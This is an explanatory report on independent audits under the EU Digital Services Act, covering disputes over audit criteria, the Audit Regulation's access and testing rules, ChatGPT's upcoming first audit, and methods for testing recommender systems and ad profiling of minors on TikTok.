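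A DSA auditor could therefore treat a certificate as some evidence about a company's internal controls. The certificate would not show whether the company obeyed the DSA, and neither ISO standard is designed to define the DSA's terms.

### When "timely" means 72 hours

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the first round of reports and expected auditors to explain, as a lawyer would, what each duty requires at a minimum. The paper's main example is the audit of Facebook by EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. Under "audit criteria", EY copied the text of the law. Where Meta had its own reading of a term, EY added it as "management's definition".

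Holznagel found no instance in which EY offered a substantive interpretation of the DSA or explained why Meta's was inadequate. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract, which is attached to the report, that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's assurance report also makes Meta responsible for "defining ambiguous terms".

Meta's choice of criterion could decide the result of an audit, however carefully EY drew the sample. Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide users' complaints in a timely manner, and Meta took this to mean within 72 hours. If Facebook decided every complaint within 72 hours but took more than 24 hours to decide a tenth of them, a random sample of 207 complaints, the size calculated in the earlier example, would contain no late decisions by Meta's definition. If "timely" meant within 24 hours, the same sample would contain about 21.

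Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, and responded with a 24-hour geo-block, which restricts content or an account in a particular region. Holznagel calls the benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers. An auditor who accepts it can check whether Facebook applied the threshold correctly, but not whether the threshold is too high.

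Meta defined "without undue delay" for complaints but not for Article 22, which gives priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations officially recognised for spotting illegal content. Solarova and colleagues point to similar gaps for other DSA terms, such as "plain and intelligible language" and the "most significant" criteria used by a recommender system.

Holznagel thinks that missing interpretations of the law also caused auditors to overlook problems. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice to turn off profiling. EY did not raise this as a problem. To do so, it would first have needed to decide whether Article 38 requires platforms to keep that choice or only to offer it.

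FTI Consulting, which audited X, did somewhat better. Holznagel notes that it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, and disclosed the benchmark it applied. A readability score is a crude measure of whether people understand a contract, but readers can see it and dispute it.

### The law or the company's benchmark

EY had some legal support for using Meta's definitions. Under the European Commission's Audit Regulation, platforms must give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and auditors must define the audit criteria on the basis of that information. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Regulation, an auditor who finds a platform compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider" but has remarks about those benchmarks should give a conclusion that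 is "positive with comments". On this reading, a platform that meets a lenient benchmark gets a comment rather than a negative conclusion.

Practical arguments support the same approach. Courts ultimately decide what the DSA means, and an accounting firm might misinterpret it. When a company sets a number, the auditor has something to measure and the public can see what the company has been aiming for. Holznagel counts these disclosures among the few useful results of the first audits.

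Holznagel replies that Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, so the law is the criterion. The Commission's rules on benchmarks can only mean that auditor and platform should use compatible metrics. They might agree, for instance, to measure the time taken to handle a complaint in hours from when a user submits it, but the platform would have no special say in how many hours are acceptable. Otherwise the auditor would be checking whether the platform complied with its own interpretation of the law.

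Auditors who interpret the law will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. Holznagel sees this as an advantage because differing readings can help the parties reach a consensus over time. That may be too optimistic, since reliable criteria are supposed to lead different auditors to similar results, and a platform that chooses its own auditor has reason to pick one who reads the law leniently.

On the main point, though, Holznagel has the better argument. The Commission's own text is mixed. Another recital expects some duties to need "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation", which makes little sense if interpretation is always the company's job. ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to determine whether the criteria are suitable, which includes whether they are neutral. An auditor could hardly decide that 72 hours is a neutral measure of "timely" without some view of what "timely"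 means.

An auditor could check the company's benchmark against a limit of its own. The report might state that, given the Commission's guidance and any court decisions, the auditor considers anything up to four days defensible for an ordinary complaint. A platform with a 72-hour benchmark would then pass, perhaps with a comment, while one with a three-week benchmark would fail even if it always met its target. Readers who thought four days too generous could take that up with the auditor.

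### Writing the criteria before the audit

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit" in which auditors work from public, standardised criteria derived from a law or another framework. Each criterion is a condition that an auditor can verify, and a system must meet all of them to count as compliant. The conditions must be specific enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each one. The proposal also calls for trained and accredited auditors. The audit then has five steps:

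1. The auditor learns how the system works and what surrounds it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
4. The auditor publishes a report that shows whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may check the draft for factual errors and important omissions.
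5. The system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

In this version the company does the testing and the auditor verifies it. Lam and colleagues also allow for a direct version, in which the auditor tests the model or speaks to the people it affects. They think the direct version may protect better against rubber-stamping, while verification may be more efficient for large companies with internal auditors.

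One set of 14 audit criteria for New York's law on hiring tools has eight on the calculation of bias, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The criteria include more detailed conditions. One requires the company to justify what it counts as a positive outcome for a candidate, since a tool might look fair if the company counts interviews and unfair if it counts job offers. Another requires that whoever is accountable for bias has influence over changes to the product.

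The same method could break the DSA's duty on complaints into specific criteria. A platform might have to define when the handling time for a complaint starts, set a maximum time and justify it, measure delays in every language it supports, and name somebody responsible for late cases. An auditor could check most of this fairly easily. Assessing the justification for the maximum time would still require a legal judgment, so written criteria would narrow the dispute between EY's approach and Holznagel's without ending it.

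It also matters who writes the criteria. Facebook supplied the definitions for its audit. In New York, Lam and colleagues' firm wrote its own criteria, but they admit that little stops a competitor from making its audits as easy to pass as possible. They also warn that companies may capture the bodies that set standards. They do not report testing whether two auditors would agree when applying the 14 criteria to the same tool, so the reliability of the criteria remains unproven.

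Holznagel suggests that the Commission could support voluntary standards for DSA audits, as Article 44 of the DSA allows, or revise the Audit Regulation. If a common standard set a time limit for ordinary complaints, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok would apply the same limit, and neither company would gain by proposing a longer one.

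## What the law lets auditors see and requires them to do

To apply a common time limit for complaints, an auditor must be able to see when the complaints arrived. Article 37 of the DSA gives auditors access to a platform's data and premises and obliges the company to answer their questions. The European Commission set out the details in the Audit Regulation. An audit covers all the company's due diligence duties under the DSA, such as handling complaints, explaining recommender systems and reducing systemic risks. It also covers any commitments the company has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct.

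### Hiring the auditor

The company pays for the audit and picks the auditor without needing a regulator's approval. Before choosing, it must check that the candidate is independent. The rules ban fees tied to the audit's result, for example. The candidate also needs expertise in managing risk and the technical skill to examine the service. The European Commission suggests certificates, earlier audits and scientific publications as evidence.

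Few firms know both accountancy and machine learning, so a company may hire several organisations, and an auditor may subcontract part of the work. Each organisation must be independent, but they can pool their expertise. An accounting firm could bring in computer scientists to examine a ranking model. The report template, reproduced on EUR-Lex, has fields for each team member's name, qualifications and work, so readers should be able to check whether anyone who understands recommender systems took part.

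Each year's auditor also checks whether the company followed the audit rules the year before, including those on choosing the auditor. If the same firm did the earlier audit, it is partly reviewing its own appointment and work. It must explain how it stayed objective, but the company does not have to hire another auditor.

The platform and the auditor sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, the start and end dates, the people who will handle requests for data and a procedure for settling disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to the report and discloses any changes made to it during the audit.

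### What the company hands over first

Article 5(1) of the Audit Regulation requires the company to send the auditor a basic set of documents before the auditor carries out any procedures.

In the earlier example of a setting that turns off personalised recommendations, the company would have to describe the controls meant to keep the setting working, such as an automatic test before each launch, and supply all its past and present measurements. It would also have to disclose its own benchmark for compliance, perhaps that 99.5% of test feeds must show no influence from the user's history. Past measurements are especially useful because they could reveal that the company lowered the benchmark after missing it.

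The company must also explain which departments make the relevant decisions, where it stores its data, and how its algorithms work and affect one another. It has to share any existing analysis of where it is most likely to break the law or where its controls might fail, but it doesn't have to create one for the auditor.

### Access during the work

Article 5(2) covers the auditor's later requests. The company must give access without undue delay to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and to its documents, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises. The same applies to relevant subcontractors.

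An auditor needs personal data to check whether real users' histories still affect their feeds after they turn off profiling. The auditor may also need an engineer to operate the test environment and explain the results. If an outside company moderates posts, its training material may explain a pattern of wrong removals better than anything in the platform's own files. The European Commission also mentions outside suppliers' algorithms for recommending content or advertisements.

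A test environment is a copy of the system in which engineers can try things without affecting users. If the copy differs from the live service, it could mislead an auditor. Under the Audit Regulation, an error or omission in the test environment counts as a misstatement, whether or not the company intended it.

The right of access covers trade secrets. Under the DSA, auditors must keep what they learn confidential, even after the audit ends, but this duty must not hinder the audit.

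The word "necessary" is the weak point, since the company and the auditor may disagree about what the audit needs. An auditor cannot search an office or fine a company that delays. However, the auditor also assesses whether the company has met its duty to cooperate with the current audit, so obstruction can lead to a negative conclusion. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), obstruction may also lead to an investigation by the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

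### The ban on interference

Article 37 requires the company to help the auditor and forbids it to hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit. The European Commission says this rules out guidance, incentives or contract terms that influence the auditor's choice of methods, tests or conclusions.

That is difficult to separate from ordinary cooperation. Freshfields' *The rise of audits as a regulatory tool for tech* (2025), a law firm's guide for technology companies, advises them to set aside resources to explain the legal requirements to auditors who may be new to them. A company can legitimately explain how it understands a duty, but if the auditor has no view of its own, that explanation may determine what the auditor looks for. EY's agreement with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the ban because it limited what EY could conclude, although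 EY may have wanted that limit as much as Meta did.

### Planning the audit

Before starting any procedures, the auditor analyses the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty. Article 9 requires the auditor to consider the type of service, its users, the society in which it operates, and how likely a crisis is and how severe it would be. A marketplace has different risks from a video platform, and a service used mainly by children needs closer attention to their safety than one used mainly by professionals. The auditor also draws on earlier audits of the company and, where relevant, published audits of similar services. If new evidence materially changes the assessed risk, the auditor must update the analysis.

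The auditor then writes down the criteria, the materiality threshold, the planned tests and the evidence to collect. The final report has to describe this original plan and any later changes, so readers should be able to tell if an auditor planned to compare 2,000 feeds but compared only 50. Scientists register their methods before an experiment for a similar reason.

### When auditors must test an algorithm

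The European Commission distinguishes tests (measurements, experiments or other checks) from "substantive analytical procedures", in which the auditor assesses information to infer whether the company complied. Article 10(5) sets the minimum use of each. The table shows how these minimums apply to the setting that turns off profiling.

| What the auditor examines | Minimum work | When | Example |
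|---|---|---|---|
| The company's controls | Tests and analysis | Always | Plant a fault and see whether the check before launch catches it |
| Compliance with the duty | Analysis | Always | Study the code, logs and release records to see whether a user's history can reach the feed |
| Compliance with the duty | Tests | If the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary | Give two accounts opposite histories, turn profiling off and compare their feeds |

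So an auditor with no doubts could reach a positive conclusion about the setting without comparing two feeds. Under one stricter recital, methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, which may be run on the live service or designed to make the system fail. But another recital provides for tests only "in certain cases", and recitals create no duties of their own, so an auditor who relied on Article 10 would have the stronger legal position.

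Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's professional judgment, from outside information or from events during the audit, such as a crisis that requires the company to act. In any of these cases, the auditor must treat the doubts as real and adapt the audit to get the evidence. For outside information, the European Commission names official reports, its own guidance and audits of codes of conduct, but the words "in particular" leave the list open. The campaign groups' complaint about the profiling setting on Facebook and Instagram seems to qualify. Researchers who test a platform from outside and publish convincing results may therefore be able to get the auditor to run a test inside the company.

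Much still depends on how sceptical the auditor is. Tidy records give an auditor little reason for doubt, even when they are wrong. An auditor who knows little about recommender systems is also less likely to notice that an explanation doesn't make sense, and so less likely to have to test it.

The rule also sets different testing requirements for different algorithms. A classifier that finds illegal posts usually serves as one of the company's controls, and auditors must always test controls. A ranking model is more often something the controls are supposed to check. Unless it also works as a control, auditors have to test it only when doubts arise or they consider a test necessary.

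### Samples that follow the changes

Some platforms wanted audits to examine a single point in time, according to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), which summarises 44 responses to the draft rules. The Commission instead required each audit to start where the last one ended, so that the audits cover every month.

Article 12 requires samples to represent the whole audited period. When choosing them, the auditor must consider changes to the service and the context in which it operates, personalisation, and concerns about groups such as minors and minorities. The company may not interfere in the selection.

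Suppose the profiling setting failed completely for 30 days of a 278-day period and then worked again. If the auditor drew 207 feeds evenly from the whole period, about 22 would come from those 30 days. If all 207 came from the final month, the auditor would see no sign of the failure.

### The questions on systemic risk

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are hard to audit, so the European Commission gives auditors a list of questions for each.

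Article 13 requires the auditor to judge the result of the risk assessment as well as the process. The auditor must check whether the company identified the right risks, including those specific to one country or language, and whether it judged their probability and severity appropriately. A platform that studied dieting videos only in English could fail this standard even if it followed its own procedure perfectly.

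Companies must also assess the risks of any new function before launching it if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The auditor checks whether the company identified the right functions, which at a company like Meta means finding the few that qualify among hundreds of launches a year.

Article 14 directs auditors to the DSA's list of possible measures against the risks, such as age checks and deepfake labels. Auditors must consider whether the company was right to reject any it didn't use. They also assess whether the company's measures together address all the risks and whether it designed and carried them out properly, with particular attention to fundamental rights. For example, a filter that hides dieting videos from teenagers may also hide advice on recovering from an eating disorder.

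The auditor then compares how the company dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a measure. An auditor could satisfy this wording just by reading two versions of a policy. But the same article also requires the auditor to judge whether the measure was effective. For that, the auditor would want to know whether teenagers saw fewer harmful videos, and whether they would have seen fewer even without the measure.

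Auditors must decide whether the company's risk assessment was appropriate and whether its measures worked, though they do not have to produce a risk assessment of their own. The German Marshall Fund's reading, that auditors check the process without reassessing the risks, is therefore too narrow. Auditors can base their judgment on the confidential version of the company's risk report, reports on other platforms and public research. They also evaluate how the company's compliance officers did their jobs and how involved senior management was.

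As with other duties, the auditor must test the controls but has to test the measures themselves only if there is reasonable doubt or the auditor considers it necessary. An auditor could therefore accept a company's claim that a new filter protects teenagers based on analysis alone, without testing the filter.

### From separate conclusions to one opinion

The auditor grades the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments can concern the company's benchmarks or recommend improvements, but they don't affect the conclusion that the company complied. All three grades require reasonable assurance, so an auditor needs sufficient evidence to fail a company as well as to pass it.

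The overall opinion on the DSA is positive if all of these conclusions are positive, positive with comments if at least one has comments and none is negative, and negative if any is negative. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each code of conduct, so breaking a voluntary commitment doesn't change the opinion on the legal duties.

The overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a company did. A company that published one report late could get the same opinion as one that failed to protect children. Suppose a platform has 30 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so it would receive a negative opinion in roughly four years out of five.

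A temporary breach can also lead to a negative conclusion. In the example of the setting that failed for 30 days, the auditor would record that the company complied for the rest of the period. Readers who look only at the overall grade would miss this.

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion on a duty has to explain why. The European Commission did not make clear how this affects the overall opinion. If the auditor reached no conclusion on recommender systems, but gave one "positive with comments" and no negative conclusions elsewhere, the literal wording of the rules would allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments". If all the other conclusions were "positive", none of the three grades would fit.

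### What happens after the report

The auditor can recommend changes, with a timetable, for any conclusion that is not fully positive, and must do so where the overall opinion is not positive. If the auditor proposes specific measures to achieve compliance, the report must explain how they would affect the materiality threshold.

The company has one month to adopt an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative steps it has taken to fix a breach. The repairs can take longer than a month.

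A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The company sends the complete audit report to the European Commission and to the national regulator in the country where the company is established, and those two authorities decide whether to investigate. The company must also publish the report within three months of receiving it, together with its risk assessment and implementation report.

The public may see less than regulators do. Before publishing the audit report, the company can remove confidential information and details that could weaken security, undermine public safety or harm users. The DSA requires it to explain these removals to regulators but not to the public. The auditor must attach the results of any tests on algorithms, which are among the parts a company is most likely to consider confidential.

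### The first audit of ChatGPT

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is about to enter this system. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, and designated the social network Reddit and the games service Roblox very large online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the three services' combined monthly audience in the EU at 262.9 million. They bring the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

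The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company. The dates in the table apply if OpenAI received its notice on the day of the announcement and everybody uses all the time allowed. Reddit and Roblox would have the same timetable.

| Step | Rule | Date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Audited period starts | Four months after notification | About 31 December 2026 |
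| Audited period ends | Early enough to finish the report on time | Early October 2027, if it is as long as YouTube's first period |
| Auditor completes the report | Within a year of the start | End of December 2027 |
| OpenAI adopts an implementation report, if needed | Within a month of receiving the recommendations | End of January 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes the reports | Within three months of receiving the audit report | End of March 2028 |

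The public may therefore have to wait 19 months after the designation for the first audit report. If ChatGPT broke a rule on the first day of the audited period, nearly 15 months could pass before the public learned of it from the audit. Regulators would have the report sooner, because the European Commission expects the company to send it to them within a month.

A year is also short for a first audit, because the auditor has no earlier one to build on. In the 2023 consultation, some audit firms and platforms warned that the timing would be difficult and that reasonable assurance would be hard to reach the first time.

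The European Commission considered chat functions based on large language models when it wrote the rules. It expects the auditor to examine the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong they are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods. This leaves much to the judgment of whoever audits ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers depend on what each user types and can't be listed in advance like the items in a feed.

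A company can challenge its designation in court. As of October 2026, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had both lost such cases in the EU's General Court and appealed, according to Peers.

### Other ways to see inside a platform

An audit is one of several legal ways to obtain a platform's internal information. The European Commission and national regulators can demand data directly and require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. The Commission can also appoint its own auditors to help it monitor a platform.

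Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers access to platform data. They apply to the national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Auditors have broader access and don't face this objection, but researchers choose their own questions and don't work for the platform.

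The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, has a narrower audit requirement than the DSA. Under Article 15, these "gatekeepers" must give the Commission an independently audited description of the techniques they use to profile consumers, whereas a DSA auditor has to decide whether the company met its duties.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, obtain a report from a "skilled person". Ofcom can appoint this expert itself or have the company appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. Freshfields points out that UK audits, unlike those under the DSA, are not automatic, although Ofcom consulted in 2023 on requiring a yearly audit of risk management.

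| Route | Who chooses the examiner | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | The company | Regulators in full, the public with redactions |
| Vetted research under the DSA | Researchers apply and the national regulator approves them | The public, free of charge |
| Profiling description under the Digital Markets Act | The company | The Commission and the EU's data protection board in full, the public as an overview |
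| UK skilled person's report | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | Ofcom, with no general duty to publish |

UK law lets the regulator choose the auditor, so a company doesn't pick its own, but users have no right to read the report. The DSA requires a public report every year but lets the company choose its auditor. Lawmakers could combine the two by letting the regulator choose the auditor and requiring the company to publish the report.

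The EU could consider such changes in its evaluation of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, published on 4 December 2026, invites evidence by 22 January 2027 on how well the law has worked. It lists complaint handling, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct among the subjects, but not audits. Respondents could still raise audits, because Article 91 of the DSA requires the evaluation to cover the effectiveness of supervision and enforcement. The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, about a month before ChatGPT's first audit report is due.

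## What tests can show from inside and outside the company

The EU's Audit Regulation requires auditors to test algorithms in some situations but lets them choose the test. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) sets out the decisions in order. Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app feeds teenagers too many dieting videos. The auditor names the algorithm and the harm, then decides whether counting the videos is enough or the test must show that the algorithm is responsible, since teenagers may be searching for them. That decision largely determines how much help the auditor needs from the company.

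Next, the auditor chooses whether to observe what users see, feed in inputs and study the outputs, study the users themselves, or read documents. The auditor also picks a measure, such as dieting videos per hour, and a way to collect the data. After planning for problems such as blocked accounts, the auditor runs the test, checks whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions, and reports the result and its limits.

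To show that an algorithm caused an outcome, a tester usually has to change one thing, keep everything else the same and see what happens. Some methods make this much easier than others.

### Reading code and asking engineers

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British survey of test methods, recommends code review to find out what an algorithm is meant to do and, if it uses machine learning, what goal it optimises. An auditor also needs the configuration, meaning the weights and switches that engineers can change without rewriting the code.

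The main difficulty with code review is scale. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, individual engineers in large companies rarely understand how every part of the platform works. Harpenau and colleagues add that harmful behaviour is seldom written into the code. A model trained to increase watch time may learn to send dieting videos to unhappy teenagers without anyone writing a rule to do so. Code review can therefore rule out some faults but reveals little about what users see.

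Interviews help an auditor find the relevant code. Engineers can explain which of a thousand models affect teenagers, why somebody changed a weight, and which parts of the system tend to break. The auditor then checks their answers against the records.

### Logs and the company's own measurements

With good logs, an auditor can examine what happened to real users over the whole audited period, which outsiders can't do. For example, the auditor could take every account that turned profiling off and check what data the ranking model received.

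The company must have kept the right records, though. Harpenau and colleagues warn that platforms typically don't store personalised feeds in a form that anyone can retrieve later. An auditor appointed early enough could ask the company to save a random selection of feeds throughout the year. Logs can also be wrong, for example because an engineer forgot to record one of the model's inputs.

Many companies already measure how well their moderation works. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods in platforms' first reports on systemic risks. Snapchat checks random samples every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules, and reports a margin of error of 5%. If this means five percentage points, it is too wide to be much use for violations that affect less than 1% of posts. At YouTube, people review random samples to estimate how many violations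 its systems missed, but the company did not disclose the sample size.

An auditor who re-runs such a measurement should do more than recalculate the figure. Independent reviewers can judge the same posts again, which may show that the company's reviewers were too lenient. But if the company left live streams out of its sample, the auditor has to draw a new sample to see what the first one missed.

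### Trials and experiments

In a test environment, an auditor can control exactly what goes into the system. If a classifier removes a post about one religious group, the auditor can swap in the name of another group and submit it again. If the classifier now leaves the post up, the name made the difference. The auditor can also try to defeat the classifier with misspellings or unusual slang. Auditors usually need the company's help to run such tests, although Harpenau and colleagues mention one study that uploaded potentially harmful content to a sealed-off area of a live platform without the company's help.

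Test environments suit classifiers better than recommender systems, because a feed depends on the behaviour of millions of people, which is hard to reproduce. A company's A/B experiments avoid this problem by giving a random group of real users one version of a feature and comparing them with users who have another version. Because the groups are random, any difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feature. LinkedIn's engineers, for instance, tested a change to the ranking of job candidates on a random half of users.

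An auditor who can read a company's records of past experiments may learn what the company knew. The records might show that a change to the feed raised watch time and also led teenagers to report more videos. However, the company chose what to test and measure. If it never counted dieting videos, the experiment can't show whether teenagers saw more of them. The auditor should ask for a full list of experiments, including abandoned ones, because the company could otherwise present only those that make it look good.

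Outsiders can sometimes run their own experiments. Harpenau and colleagues describe one in which the economists Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay hid Amazon's own brands from one group of shoppers, the same number of randomly chosen products from a second group, and nothing from a third. By including the second group, the economists could separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from the effect of having fewer products to choose from.

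### Content before and after moderation

To judge a moderation system, an auditor needs to know both what it caught and what it missed. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish between samples taken before posts go online, which show what people try to upload, and samples taken after the platform has moderated them, which show what remains for users to see.

Suppose people upload 10,000 posts to a platform and 100 of them are illegal. The platform removes 80 of these and mistakenly removes 40 lawful posts. Of the 9,880 posts still online, 20 are illegal, or 0.2%. On a second platform, only 20 of 10,000 uploads are illegal, and the platform removes nothing. Illegal posts again make up 0.2% of what users can see. Samples taken after moderation would make the two platforms look equally good, although one caught 80% of the illegal posts and the other caught none. The samples would also leave out the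 40 lawful posts that the first platform removed.

Outsiders can generally study only the content that is still online, and the amount shrinks over time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter, now X, in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. At that rate, someone collecting posts a year late would miss more than a fifth of them.

Sampling each language or type of content separately ensures that small groups, such as posts in Maltese, are represented, but with too many groups each sample becomes too small to interpret. A sample that skips the weeks before an election could miss most of the election misinformation.

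Someone then has to decide which of the sampled posts are illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people label each post, using written rules for the risk in question, and that a team of experts settle their disagreements. The labellers need to see the surrounding conversation, because a "yes, let's do that" that looks harmless on its own may be a reply to an antisemitic post.

The raw rate of agreement between labellers can be misleading. Suppose two people review 200 posts and each marks 10 as illegal, but they agree on only five of those. They still agree on 190 posts out of 200, or 95%, because most posts are obviously lawful. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Sekwenz and colleagues recommend, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

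kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The labellers would agree on 90.5% of posts by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is about 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. An auditor who reported only the 95% agreement would hide how often the labellers disagreed about the posts that mattered.

In the first DSA audits, EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. That may be enough to confirm that a control usually works, but a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of cases. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that EY did not explain in its reports which attributes it had checked or which risks they related to.

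### Automated accounts

An outsider can create accounts, program them to behave like particular users and record what the platform shows them. The tester controls each account's age, location and behaviour, and so can change one of these at a time. The work is laborious because testers need separate software for each platform, and platforms may demand a phone number for each account and may block accounts that look automated. The accounts also behave more simply than people do.

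Two accounts can get different feeds even if nothing about them differs. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared accounts with the same set-up and found that their feeds overlapped by only 11% on average, with individual pairs ranging from 2% to 28%. The overlap is the number of videos shown to both accounts divided by the number shown to at least one. If each account received 100 videos, an 11% overlap means about 20 were the same. A tester who compared one teenage account with one adult account would therefore find large differences even if TikTok ignored age.

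Auditors can run several accounts of each type and check whether the differences between types are larger than those within them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used nine left-leaning accounts, eight right-leaning ones and five new ones. This gave 231 pairs of accounts to compare for each video, 157 of them between groups. On most videos, the comments appeared in largely the same order for all accounts. On some, the order differed substantially more between accounts with different political leanings than within each group.

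In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds to users. They found that marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective way to get the algorithm to stop showing a topic. But the option was hard to find, and once the accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic often took over their feeds again. An auditor who pressed the button once and saw the feed change would have missed the topic's return.

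Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *ClipMind*, looked for rabbit holes, in which a feed leads users to ever more extreme videos. They found no evidence of them for two interests, war and mental health, but other interests or behaviour might still lead to one. Le (2025) describes a way to search more widely, using a program called AutoLike that learns by trial and error which actions push TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic or mood. Le tried it in eight experiments. Such a program can show what kinds of feed the algorithm can produce, but not how many real users get them.

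Outside tests give the clearest results when they check a company's statement against a fact that the tester controls. TikTok, for example, offers users explanations of why it recommended a video. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, May 2024) reported that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an automated account that had never posted a comment.

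The researchers knew that the account had made no comments, so they could prove TikTok's explanation wrong without a comparison group. Their test could not show why it was wrong. TikTok might have misread the account's activity or attached a stock phrase without checking it. Somebody with access to the code behind the explanations could probably find out why. An auditor who relied on the explanations as evidence of how the feed works would have been misled.

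### Donated data and interface checks

Real users can donate records of what they watched and did. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) mentions a donation programme that let researchers study TikTok users' watch time over several months, far longer than most automated tests. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) also used real users' data and found that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos in each person's feed drew on that person's known interests. Following accounts and liking videos had the strongest effect on personalisation.

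Those results agreed with those of an earlier study that used automated accounts, which is reassuring because the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Donated data come from real behaviour, but donors differ in many ways that researchers can't see, so it is hard to tell why their feeds differ. People who agree to share their viewing history may also differ from those who refuse.

Interface checks are simpler. The tester opens the app, looks for an option or label that the law requires, and tries it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 50 TikTok videos by 15 influencers. Some influencers disclosed advertising only with a hashtag or discount code, and others chose the wrong label, apparently without TikTok correcting it. TikTok's own ad labels sometimes differed between the app and the desktop site, so a check of one version does not cover the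 other. An interface check can prove that a button is missing, but not that an existing button works as the platform says.

### A full test: advertising to minors

Article 28 of the DSA bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues propose a test of this ban that needs no help from the company. The tester creates one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and locations. The tester builds up a history for each account by searching for and watching videos on its assigned interest, then uses the account for up to an hour a day, perhaps for 20 days, and counts the ads that match that interest. If the minors' accounts don't get significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the tester would conclude that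 the platform is profiling minors.

That last step is flawed. A platform that obeys the law could fail because a small test recorded too few ads to show a significant difference. A platform could also pass by showing minors half as many profiled ads as adults, although the law bans showing minors any. The test needs to establish whether minors' interests affect their ads at all.

When Solarova and colleagues ran a version of the test on TikTok in December 2025, they improved the comparison by using pairs of accounts in Germany. Each pair had one account for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21, both with the same single interest. A language model judged from each video's description whether it matched that interest. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest, for an hour a day over ten days. The team dropped a fourth pair, interested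 in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.

The remaining six accounts received 7,095 videos. A second AI model used three frames from each video to classify whether it was commercial and what it was about. Two members of the team checked 113 videos by hand, and their labels for the type of video matched the model's about 90% of the time.

For each account, the team calculated the share of ads that matched its interest. They then subtracted the share of ads on the same topic seen by accounts of the same age group with other interests:

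profiling effect = share of matching ads − share of ads on that topic for other accounts

For example, 58 of the 301 ads (19.3%) shown to the adult interested in fitness were about fitness, compared with 19 of the 214 (8.9%) shown to the other two adults. The profiling effect is the difference, 10.4 percentage points. The table separates ads that TikTok was paid to show from promotional posts by influencers and brands, which it was not paid to show.

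| Account | Paid ads on its topic | Paid ads on that topic, others of its age group | Promotional posts on its topic | Promotional posts on that topic, others of its age group |
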